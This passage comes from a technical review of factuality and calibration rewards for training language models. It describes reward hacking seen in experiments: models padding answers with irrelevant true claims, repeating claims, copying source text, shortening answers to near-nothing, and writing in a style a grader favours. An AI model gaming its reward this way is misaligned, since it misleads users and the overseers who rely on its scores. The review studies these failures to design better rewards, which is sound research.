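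Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked these results. They graded with VeriScore in both training and testing, although with different underlying models. Since VeriScore doesn't measure relevance, only the win rate, of their measures, can reveal filler.

### A reproduction of five methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent test of Meta's reward and four other methods. FLAME trains on answers ranked by precision, and FactAlign labels answers by F1. KnowRL and FAITH train on short questions and give credit for some refusals. Amatya and colleagues repeated each method in its original setting but could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. For example, they reproduced FLAME's gain in factuality, but its answers had a win rate of 37.7% instead of the published 51.2%.

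They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method, using that method's own data, and gave all the models the same tests: two long-answer test sets, 1,000 SimpleQA questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. For long answers, they also calculated scores that give no credit for irrelevant claims. The table shows the results for biographies and TruthfulQA.

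| Method | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1@20, relevant claims only | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 | 40.3% |
| Meta's reward | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 | 23.1% |
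| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 | 17.0% |

Only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's, both on biographies and both after irrelevant claims stopped earning credit. Meta's reward raised F1 by 0.017. FAITH had higher precision, but its biographies averaged three words, an extreme case of shortening. FAITH's reward doesn't seem to have caused this, because the answers were already that short after the supervised stage, which used short reference answers as examples.

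The supervised stage also explains the drop in TruthfulQA accuracy with Meta's method, since accuracy was already down to 23.6% before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the model. Precision on biographies fell from 0.353 to 0.342, and the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718 during training.

Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with Meta's reward. In an earlier run, they asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model said it might not have any information about him, explained what garden designers do, named a few famous ones and apologized for knowing nothing about him. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it gave facts about the soprano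 Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

That run accidentally left out the relevance term, but the term could not have changed the ranking much. It adds at most 0.1, so the painter's biography would score at most 0.67, well below the answer about Suarez. An answer that said only "I don't know" about Suarez would have contained no claims and earned at most 0.1. Meta's reward therefore favors following an honest "I don't know" with facts about something else. A second run with the relevance term produced similar results, and its reward still rose with the number of filler claims.

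Every method that gave long answers produced filler in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies, so the 36% rate under Meta's reward, which is at the bottom of that range, doesn't show that the reward caused the filler. A language model flagged the irrelevant claims, and a human audit suggests that it flagged too many. The run was also much smaller than Meta's. It used 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published amount, and updated a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. Amatya and colleagues predicted beforehand that the gains would be far below the published ones. The reproduction shows that the reward gives credit for filler, but it is weak evidence of how much filler full training produces or whether Meta's published gains are real. The win rates in Meta's own experiments are better evidence that training on precision makes answers less relevant.

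### Repetition and copying

A claim counter can also reward repetition. Amatya and colleagues describe a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers in which VeriScore counted two nearly identical claims, that she was "a community leader" and "an community leader", and marked both as supported. Repeating a supported claim raises precision whenever the answer also contains an unsupported one, and it raises F1 as well.

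*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same problem in a model trained to write critiques and rewarded for matching human ones. When the reward measured recall, the model wrote too many critiques. When the reward was based on F1, the model eventually wrote the same critique over and over, so its reward for critiques rose while its final judgments got worse. The remedy was to have the grader check for repeated arguments first.

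When a model writes its answer from supplied documents and the grader checks it against the same documents, the model can easily score well by copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as reward hacking and cites earlier research in which readers found answers less useful when they contained more copying. It also tries to remove trivially true sentences by checking each sentence against the question alone.

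### An all-or-nothing reward

Padding works because true claims can make up for false ones in the count. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by scoring the answer as a whole. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if the grader finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The grader, Qwen3-32B, reads the answer alongside eight relevant passages from web pages saved before training. Because it doesn't extract claims, it is two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

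Adding ten true but irrelevant claims to the painter's biography would raise its precision from 0.60 to 0.73. An answer with one contradicted claim still scores 0 under the all-or-nothing reward, no matter how many true claims it contains.

The incentive to shorten answers, however, is as strong as it can be. Each claim multiplies the expected reward by its own chance of passing, so the break-even probability is 1 and dropping any doubtful claim raises the expected reward. If an answer makes 20 claims and each independently has a 95% chance of passing, the whole answer passes only 36% of the time. With ten such claims, it passes 60% of the time. Answering "I don't know" always earns 1 because it contradicts nothing.

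Two features of the method reduce this problem. The grader checks for contradictions rather than missing support, so an obscure claim that none of the passages mention doesn't lower the reward. GRPO's penalty for diverging from the original model also helps, because that model usually gives long answers. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model wrote very short answers that earned the reward but told the user little. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

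The researchers trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on questions from real conversations with chatbots. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval uses a language model to estimate how much people would like the answers. It is also one of the ten skill tests, which include mathematics and coding.

| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | Average on ten skill tests |
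|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Quality score from a language model | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model dropped about three quarters of its wrong claims and hardly any correct ones. It must have had some ability to tell them apart, since dropping claims at random would have removed more than half of the correct ones. The smaller model's average score on the skill tests fell from 58.7 to 58.2.

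The larger model also learned to decline some short questions. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it abstained 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. When the instructions required an answer, it was right about as often as before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

The VeriScore reward in this comparison is the share of claims that are supported. As described, it lacks the relevance term in Meta's reward, so it corresponds to Meta's precision-only run, which also lost quality. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the all-or-nothing reward is better than Meta's full formula. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any skill test, which helps explain why skills were preserved. But this rule didn't prevent the VeriScore run from losing 23% on AlpacaEval.

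Another of their experiments points more directly to counting as the cause of padding. They still checked for contradictions, but rewarded the share of claims that had none instead of requiring the whole answer to have none. The model padded its answers with true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Replacing the all-or-nothing verdict with a factuality rating from 0 to 10 also failed, because the model learned to write in a style that the grader rated higher.

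The all-or-nothing approach doesn't always preserve detail. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) tested strict rewards of this kind, and one model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps. That model had learned to write long answers by imitating another model's reasoning, and the paper conjectures that a strict reward overwrites a style learned this way more easily. Answers can shrink because the reward penalizes unsupported content but not missing content, so the paper proposes also rewarding answers for including what they should contain.

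### Adding precision to a rubric

A rubric is a list of what an answer should contain. For a medical question, it might require the answer to name a likely cause and say when to see a doctor. Each item has a weight, and the standard reward is the share of the total weight that the answer covers. This is a form of recall, so useless or false material doesn't lower the score unless the rubric forbids it.

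In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the standard reward on 12,519 medical questions. Rubric coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became nearly four times as long. GPT-5.4 preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 3.1% of the time. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the trained model answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and began another answer, several times in a row.

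Their alternative, FORK, uses the F-beta formula to combine coverage with a stricter kind of precision. It splits an answer into units of about one sentence and counts a unit only if it is both correct and necessary. To judge necessity, a language model matches units to rubric items. Each item is worth one point, split equally among the units that address it, so three units that address the same item each get a third of a point. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the language model sets for each answer.

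The painter's biography shows how this reward differs from the others. Assume that the rubric has ten equally weighted items and the biography covers six, that all 12 supported claims are necessary, and that the documents contradict at least one of the remaining claims. The table compares the original answer with a padded version and a version cut to one certain claim that covers one rubric item.

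| Reward | Original biography | Ten true but irrelevant claims added | Cut to one certain claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Meta's precision term | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| F1 with K = 20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| FORK with β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

FORK is the only one of these rewards that scores both altered versions below the original, and the training results were consistent with this. On the medical questions, the model trained with FORK at β = 1 covered 32.5% of the rubric, slightly less than the model trained with the standard reward, but its precision was 53.2% instead of 25.5%. Its answers were less than half as long, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the untrained model's 68.0% of the time. With β = 1.25, which gives coverage more weight, the FORK model matched the standard reward's coverage, with a precision of 49.0%.

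Simpler versions worked less well. Ryu and colleagues added two general items to the standard rubric, requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct, but the win rate reached only 4.3%. A plain average of precision and coverage gave slightly higher precision than FORK but reduced coverage to 26.2%, because high precision can make up for missing content in an average. Asking the grader directly whether each unit was necessary, without dividing up credit, gave a win rate of 44.0%.

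FORK needs a rubric for every training question, and its grader judges necessity less reliably than correctness. When Ryu and colleagues compared the training grader with the majority view of three stronger models on 40 answers, the correlation was 0.70 for correctness and 0.53 for necessity. FORK also did not make the model more accurate than it was before training. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 rated the factual correctness of FORK's medical answers at 4.81, compared with 4.90 for the untrained model and 3.77 for the model trained on rubric coverage alone.

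## Wrong verdicts and errors that count the same

An answer can get the wrong reward even when the model isn't exploiting flaws in the scoring. The grader may give a claim the wrong verdict. Most formulas also weight every claim equally, so a wrong drug dose lowers the reward as much as a wrong birthplace.

### How often verdicts are wrong

Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore's verdicts by hand. Two of them independently labelled the same 300 claims, 50 from the untrained model and 50 from each of the five trained ones. They judged each claim using only the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, without seeing VeriScore's verdict. On the claims where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

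If these figures held for the painter's biography, about 3 of its 8 rejected claims would actually have support, and its precision would be about 0.72 instead of 0.60. The grader would have rejected about 19% of the supported claims and accepted about 6% of the unsupported ones.

The audit is small, and the task was hard even for people. The two annotators agreed on 78% of the 300 claims, and both thought that 24 were not actually claims. Annotators could also answer "cannot tell from evidence", which Amatya and colleagues counted as unsupported. When the search failed to document a true claim, rejecting that claim therefore counted as a correct verdict, so VeriScore probably rejects a larger share of true claims than the audit suggests.

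The choice of evidence matters even more. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search, the untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while web search supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. The model trained with Meta's reward was slightly less precise than the untrained model when checked with web search, but significantly more precise when checked against Wikipedia. A reward based on Wikipedia alone would penalize a model for stating facts recorded only in newspapers or museum catalogues.

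Claim extraction is also unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. In one biography, it also extracted the bare titles of a singer's songs as claims and marked them as supported.

GRPO can magnify such accidents. Suppose four biographies of the painter should all score 0.60, but the extractor finds one extra supported claim in one of them, which raises its score to 13/21, or 0.62. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small difference into an advantage of +1.73, as large as the advantage of the only correct birth year in the earlier example.

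Verdicts on short answers also vary with the judge. Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA.

### What noise does to stated confidence

Let r be the share of true claims that the grader rejects and a the share of false claims that it accepts. If a claim has probability p of being true, the probability q that the grader accepts it is

q = (1 − r)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − r)p

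Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) model graders of mathematics answers the same way in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Suppose a grader rejects 20% of true claims and accepts 5% of false ones, which is close to the estimate for the painter's biography. If 90% of a language model's claims are true, the grader accepts 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 72.5% of them.

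Now suppose the reward also scores the model's stated confidence c with a proper scoring rule, whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, define this property for questions with a well-defined set of correct answers. When verdicts are noisy, the rule favors the probability of a positive verdict instead. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the verdict, which is 1 or 0. Its expected value is

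q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The average penalty is lowest when c = q. With q = 0.725, a model that honestly states 90% gets an average penalty of 0.230, while one that states 72.5% gets 0.199, so the reward encourages the model to understate its confidence.

| True chance of being right | Confidence that the reward favors |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |
| 90% | 72.5% |
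| 100% | 80% |

More training won't fix this, because the wrong number earns the highest reward. A test that uses the same grader won't reveal it either. The grader accepts 72.5% of the answers the model labels 72.5%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

If a and r are known and the same for every claim, reversing the formula gives the true probability: (0.725 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.90. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes a related correction for classifiers tested on partly wrong labels. The correction groups predictions by confidence and needs only the average error rate of the labels in each group, so it doesn't try to identify which labels are wrong.

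The grader's error rates probably differ between subjects, though. Suppose it rejects 5% of true claims about a famous painter and 40% of those about an obscure one. A model that is right 90% of the time about both would learn to state 86% confidence for the first and 54.5% for the second. Correcting both figures with an average r of 20% would give an impossible 108% and a far too low 66%.

Noise has a smaller effect on the decision to make a claim. Under F1 with K = 20, adding another claim to the painter's biography raises the expected reward if the grader is more than 30% likely to accept it. With these error rates, the claim must be more than 33% likely to be true.

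### Training on noisy verdicts

When the reward depends only on correctness, noise should do less damage. In the example, the grader accepts 80% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so right answers still earn 0.75 more on average than wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls this difference J. It finds that noise mainly slows learning as long as J is positive, and that training makes the model worse when J is negative.

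Several experiments on mathematics and programming fit this account. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs. The final score stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free score with up to 20% noise in the rewards, and within about two points with 30%. They caution that their confidence intervals allow larger losses and that an overall error rate does not fully describe what a model learns from.

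*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) corrupted the stored answers instead. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science, while a Llama model, and Qwen on problems about graphs, got worse at 50%. A wrong stored answer makes the grader reject the right response, but the model's own mistake will seldom match that answer, so J can stay positive even at 70%.

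*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the general claim that this training is robust to noisy data. It argues that in one influential experiment, some of the training answers that were supposed to be wrong were correct. It also objects to treating errors as random, because a rule-based checker makes the same mistake about the same answer every time.

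Cai and colleagues give examples of such systematic errors. A checker that expects 1/3 may reject 12/36, and in one earlier analysis, more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker marked wrong were correct. Language models used as graders tend instead to accept wrong answers. Earlier research found that they accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

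Their experiments suggest that systematic errors can be harmful even when J is positive. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a grader that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in a standard format, but 45% of those in a riskier format, such as a decimal. The grader always gave the same answer the same verdict. J was 0.75 for the standard format and 0.35 for the riskier one, yet average accuracy on six mathematics tests fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after. One plausible reason is that a wrong answer that passes once will pass every time, so training keeps reinforcing it.

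One correction is to replace each verdict, 1 or 0, with (verdict − a)/(1 − a − r). With the rates in the confidence example, an accepted answer gets 1.27 and a rejected one −0.07, so a right answer gets 1 on average and a wrong answer 0. But standard GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which cancels the correction, so Cai and colleagues had to insert the corrected values after that step.

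They also tested a correction that needs only r. It weights accepted answers by r and rejected answers by r − 1, which gives +0.2 and −0.8 when r = 0.2. These weights average zero for right answers and −0.75 for wrong ones, so the expected update pushes only against wrong answers. With the format-dependent grader, this correction raised accuracy to 31.9%.

During real training, a small language model rechecked a random sample of rejected answers, which gave an estimate of r. The table shows average accuracy on the six tests.

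| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.2% | 12.6% |
| Rule-based checker | 41.1% | 15.9% |
| Language model as grader | 29.6% | 8.7% |
| Rule-based checker with correction | 43.1% | 17.3% |

Llama was worse after training with the language-model grader than before, even though the grader can recognize equivalent answers that a rule misses. Accepting wrong answers may have done more harm than rejecting right ones.

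None of these experiments graded factual claims in long answers, where errors are probably systematic too. If the web contains little about a painter, VeriScore will tend to reject true claims about him in every answer. Training on those verdicts would teach the model to avoid poorly documented facts even when it could state them correctly.

### A wrong dose and a wrong date

Equal weights are a problem even if every verdict is right. Suppose someone asks about paracetamol, a common painkiller, and gets one of two answers with five claims each. Answer A gives the maximum daily adult dose as 40 grams instead of 4. Answer B has the right dose but dates the launch of Tylenol, an American brand of the drug, to 1965 instead of 1955. The weights in the table are invented for illustration.

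| Claim | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reduces fever | 2 | Right | Right |
| It relieves mild pain | 2 | Right | Right |
| Its American name is acetaminophen | 1 | Right | Right |
| Maximum daily dose | 10 | Wrong | Right |
| Launch of Tylenol | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| **Precision with equal weights** | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Weighted precision** | | 0.38 | 0.94 |

The formula is

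weighted precision = total weight of supported claims / total weight of all claims

This gives 6/16 for Answer A and 15/16 for Answer B. Weights also make trivial padding less effective. Adding ten true claims with a weight of 1 would raise Answer A from 0.80 to 0.93 under equal weights, but only from 0.38 to 0.62 under these weights.

Weighted precision doesn't make the model more cautious about doses, however. Let W be the total weight of an answer and S the weight of its supported claims. Adding a claim with weight w and probability p of being supported changes the expected score from S/W to (S + pw)/(W + w). The score rises exactly when p > S/W. This condition doesn't depend on w, so the break-even probability is the same for a dose as for a launch date. To require more certainty about doses, the reward has to subtract more for a wrong dose than it adds for a right one.

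The way a grader splits sentences into claims also changes how much an error counts. If Answer A adds that adults can take the 40 grams as four doses of 10 grams, six hours apart, the grader might extract one false claim or three. With three, equal-weight precision falls from 0.80 to 0.57. Splitting can also raise a score. A sentence that gives the painter's birthplace, birth year and teacher, with only the year wrong, scores 0 as one claim and 0.67 as three. Severity weights make the problem worse if each fragment of the dosing sentence gets the full weight of 10, so the grader would have to divide that weight among the fragments, and do the same when a claim is repeated.

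Weights also introduce new errors. If the grader wrongly rejects the correct dose in Answer B, equal-weight precision drops from 0.80 to 0.60, but weighted precision drops from 0.94 to 0.31. The model can also pad its answer with safe claims that carry a high weight. Suppose Answer A keeps the dangerous dose but adds that an overdose can damage the liver and that anyone who has taken one needs medical help. If each of these claims has a weight of 10, weighted precision rises from 0.38 to 0.72. A person, or more likely another language model, also has to assign the weights.

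### Systems trained with unequal weights

Some trained systems weight kinds of error rather than individual claims. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) trains a model to diagnose patients and penalizes a missed condition more than an extra one. If the model names n conditions, the reference lists m, and s of them match, the score is

s / (0.30n + 0.70m)

This is the F-beta formula with β of about 1.5. Another condition is worth naming if its probability of being on the list is more than 0.3 times the current score. At a score of 0.80, that threshold is 24%. Partial matches get partial credit. But every condition has the same weight, so missing a heart attack lowers the score as much as missing a cold.

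*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model trained with a factuality reward that weights individual claims. The reward first merges claims with nearly the same meaning, to handle repetition, then subtracts the weighted share of claims that the grader refutes or can't settle. A claim's weight is its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The paper presents this as a way to concentrate penalties on core diagnostic errors, but similarity doesn't measure harm, since a claim about a brand name can match its sentence as closely as a claim about a dose.

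A separate factor gradually increases the penalty as the rest of the answer improves, from close to zero when the task score is below 0.75 to close to full strength above 0.95. This protects the model's medical skills early in training, but it also means false claims in a poor answer receive almost no penalty.

The grader can also introduce errors, because it saves time by reusing earlier verdicts for claims with similar meanings. *Baichuan-M3* acknowledges that this may confuse claims whose doses differ slightly. The paper relies on the merging and weighting to deal with the problem, but merging by similarity could make the same mistake.

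With this reward, the share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the share of unsettled claims fell from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, also fell, from 66.2 to 65.1. The comparison is between training with and without the whole factuality reward, so it doesn't show what the weights contributed. The reported error rates also count a wrong dose the same as any other false claim.

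For customer support, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) adds up weighted violations to get a severity score, partly because F1 gives little reward for precision when recall is low. At a recall of 0.1, doubling precision from 0.5 to 1 raises F1 only from 0.17 to 0.18. The severity score replaced a judge's overall rating of whether the agent had followed the rules. This lowered the hallucination rate to 8.1% and raised the share of replies that matched the customer's intent from 60.5% to 70.5%. The new score also covered more kinds of violation than the old rating, so the weights may not account for all of the improvement.

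*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tests the weights themselves, although on image captions rather than medical answers. A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the trained model's caption with a reference caption, checks each difference against the image and grades any error on a three-level severity scale. One version of the reward is

reward = 1 − (total weight of errors) / (largest weight × number of differences)

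If the five paracetamol claims were the differences, the default weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6 would give Answer A 0.80 and Answer B 0.875, assuming the dose error is at the highest level and the date error at the lowest. Because the weights apply only to errors, this formula does require more certainty where a mistake would be worse. The break-even probability for adding another claim to Answer B is 80% if an error would be minor and 87.5% if it would be severe.

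The experiment on weights used a second version, which compares the caption's errors with those in the reference. The table shows the average number of errors per caption on 160 test images.

| Weights for the three levels | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Steeper weights reduced hallucinations by up to 39% but nearly doubled the number of missing facts. The judge probably graded invented details as more severe than omissions, in which case the weights also changed the balance between precision and recall.

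Gemini also wrote the reference captions and counted the errors in the test. Three human experts checked about 300 of its labels for hallucinations and missing facts and confirmed 87% of them. They did not check the severity grades, which the weights depend on. When GPT-5.2 graded the same captions, its counts correlated only moderately with Gemini's, at 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for missing facts.

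## Scoring a stated confidence

Precision, F1 and severity weights score only what a model claims. A model can also say how sure it is, as in "1874, and I am 70% sure", and the reward can score that number too. A scoring rule takes the stated confidence c and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and gives a penalty, which becomes a reward when its sign is reversed. A single answer can't show whether 70% was the correct figure, so a rule can only favor accurate confidences on average.

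### The Brier score and the log score

A proper rule gives the lowest expected penalty when c equals p, the true probability of being right. It is strictly proper if every other value of c gives a higher expected penalty. The binary correctness reward ignores c, so it is proper only in the trivial sense that the reward is the same for every value of c.

With correct verdicts, the expected Brier score (the squared difference between c and the outcome) is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero only when c = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The last term is the penalty that remains even when the stated confidence is honest, because it is still uncertain whether a particular answer is right.

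The log score gives a penalty of −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The expected penalty changes with c at the rate −p/c + (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is negative below c = p and positive above it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at c = p, so the log score is also strictly proper. The two rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes.

| Stated confidence | Brier penalty if wrong | Log penalty if wrong | Brier penalty if right | Log penalty if right |
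|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 1 | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |

Going from 90% to 99% raises the Brier penalty for a wrong answer by about a fifth and doubles the log penalty.

Tan and colleagues use the term miscalibration penalty for the extra expected loss from stating confidence c when the true probability is p. Under the Brier score the penalty is (c − p)², so a confidence 9 points too high has a penalty of 0.0081 whether the true probability is 60% or 90%. Under the log score, the penalty is 0.018 for stating 69% instead of 60%, but 0.144, eight times as much, for stating 99% instead of 90%. The penalty for stating 81% instead of 90% is only 0.031. A model that fully optimized either score would state the same confidences, but real training stops short of that, and the log score then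 discourages unjustified near-certainty most strongly. Damani and colleagues point out that the log score's unlimited penalty causes a different problem when the reward also includes a term for correct answers.

### Two rules that reward false certainty

Two simple alternatives to the Brier score are not proper. The first uses the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. The second is a bet in which the model gains c if it is right and loses c if it is wrong. The table shows the expected results for a model that is right 70% of the time.

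| Stated confidence | Brier penalty | Absolute error | Reward from the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 70% | **0.21** | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.30 | **0.30** | **0.40** |

The expected absolute error is p + (1 − 2p)c, which is linear in c, so it is lowest at c = 1 if p is above one half and at c = 0 if p is below. The bet has an expected reward of (2p − 1)c, which is highest at the same extremes. Under both rules, each additional point of confidence gains as much when the answer is right as it loses when the answer is wrong, so a model that is more likely right than wrong should raise its confidence all the way to 1. Under the Brier score, each additional point gains less when the answer is right and loses more when it is wrong than the point before, and the expected gain and loss balance at c = p.

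*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a reward term to protect calibration while other rewards push a model to agree with its users. It subtracts from the reward the absolute difference between the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong) and the probability the model assigns to its chosen option in a multiple-choice question. Sahoo observes that the term is highest when confidence exactly matches the outcome. This is true for each individual answer, but only complete certainty can match an outcome of 0 or 1, so the term would reward some of the overconfidence it is meant to prevent. Squaring the difference would fix this. Sahoo did not test the proposed term.

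A formula that looks just as linear can work if the model draws its answers from the probabilities it states. In *SanSi* (2026), a model chooses among listed options and earns 1 for a right choice or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability it had assigned to that choice. Suppose that on questions of a certain kind, option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%. If the model assigns them 90% and 10%, choosing A earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average and choosing B earns 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so training shifts probability toward B. At 70% and 30%, both choices earn 0 on average and the shift stops. The paper shows that the average update follows the slope of the Brier score. In each of three runs, this reward gave a lower calibration error than an ordinary supervised loss (0.064 to 0.093, against 0.079 to 0.100), with accuracy within a percentage point.

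If the right answers are known, designers can train a model that outputs probabilities directly by minimizing a proper score as an ordinary loss, without reinforcement learning. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) chose this method in *Narrow Decision Models* because it reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning with less random variation. It is harder to apply to a confidence that a chatbot writes at the end of its reasoning, because the score then depends on a long series of words the model sampled.

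### Distance to a group's accuracy

The absolute difference behaves differently when the target is the average accuracy of a group of answers instead of a single outcome. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write eight answers to each mathematics problem and compared each stated confidence with a target based partly on the share of the eight that were right. If six are right, the share is 0.75. Against that share, a stated confidence of 75% has an error of zero, and 100% has an error of 0.25.

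A model minimizes its expected squared error by stating the mean of the possible targets, and its expected absolute error by stating their median. For a single answer with a 70% chance of being right, the mean outcome is 0.7 but the median is 1. If the target is instead the share of right answers among eight, each with a 70% chance, the median is 0.75. The group target therefore removes most of the distortion, but not all. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right, all eight are right about two thirds of the time, so the median share is 1 and the model still minimizes its expected absolute error by claiming certainty. Tan and colleagues note that this reward is not proper.

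The group's accuracy is also a less noisy target than a single outcome. At p = 0.7, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.46, while the average of eight has a standard deviation of 0.16. But all eight answers get the same target, so the reward gives the model no reason to state less confidence in the two wrong answers than in the six right ones. Ma and colleagues therefore mix the group's accuracy with the answer's own outcome, which brings back part of the original problem. With equal weights and a group accuracy of 0.7, the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by stating 85%.

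In their experiments, the own-outcome target did better than this analysis suggests. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the calibration error was 0.209 with the group target alone, 0.138 with the own outcome alone and 0.128 with the mixture. The group target was best on MATH-500, where the model was right about 90% of the time, and by far the worst on the competition problems of AIME 2025, where it was right about 30% of the time. This may be because the own-outcome target pushes confidence in doubtful answers toward 0%, which produces a low error on a test where most answers are wrong. If so, its low error on hard problems doesn't show that the model learned to state true probabilities.

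### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Evaluators sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin, they calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If 40 answers in one bin average 90% confidence and 30 are right, the gap is 0.15. If the other 60 answers fall in a second bin, average 60% confidence and 36 are right, the gap is 0. The ECE for all 100 answers is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.06.

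Discrimination is how well the stated confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, and ECE doesn't measure it. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

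The model described earlier is certain and right on half of its questions and has a 20% chance of being right on each of the others, so it is right 60% of the time overall. The table compares four ways it could state its confidence.

| Confidence on the easy half and on the hard half | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 100% and 20% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
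| 100% and 100% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 51% and 50% | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

A model that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but a user learns nothing about which answers to check. In the last row, the confidences separate easy questions from hard ones as well as 100% and 20% do, even though they are badly calibrated. Of the three measures, only the Brier score ranks the honest and informative model first, because it depends on both calibration and discrimination.

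The last row also shows a weakness of bins. The true gaps are 49 points on the easy questions and 30 points on the hard ones, but they go in opposite directions and mostly cancel out because both confidences fall into the same bin. The choice of bins therefore affects the result. Damani and colleagues use ten bins, while Sahoo gives each bin the same number of answers to avoid nearly empty bins.

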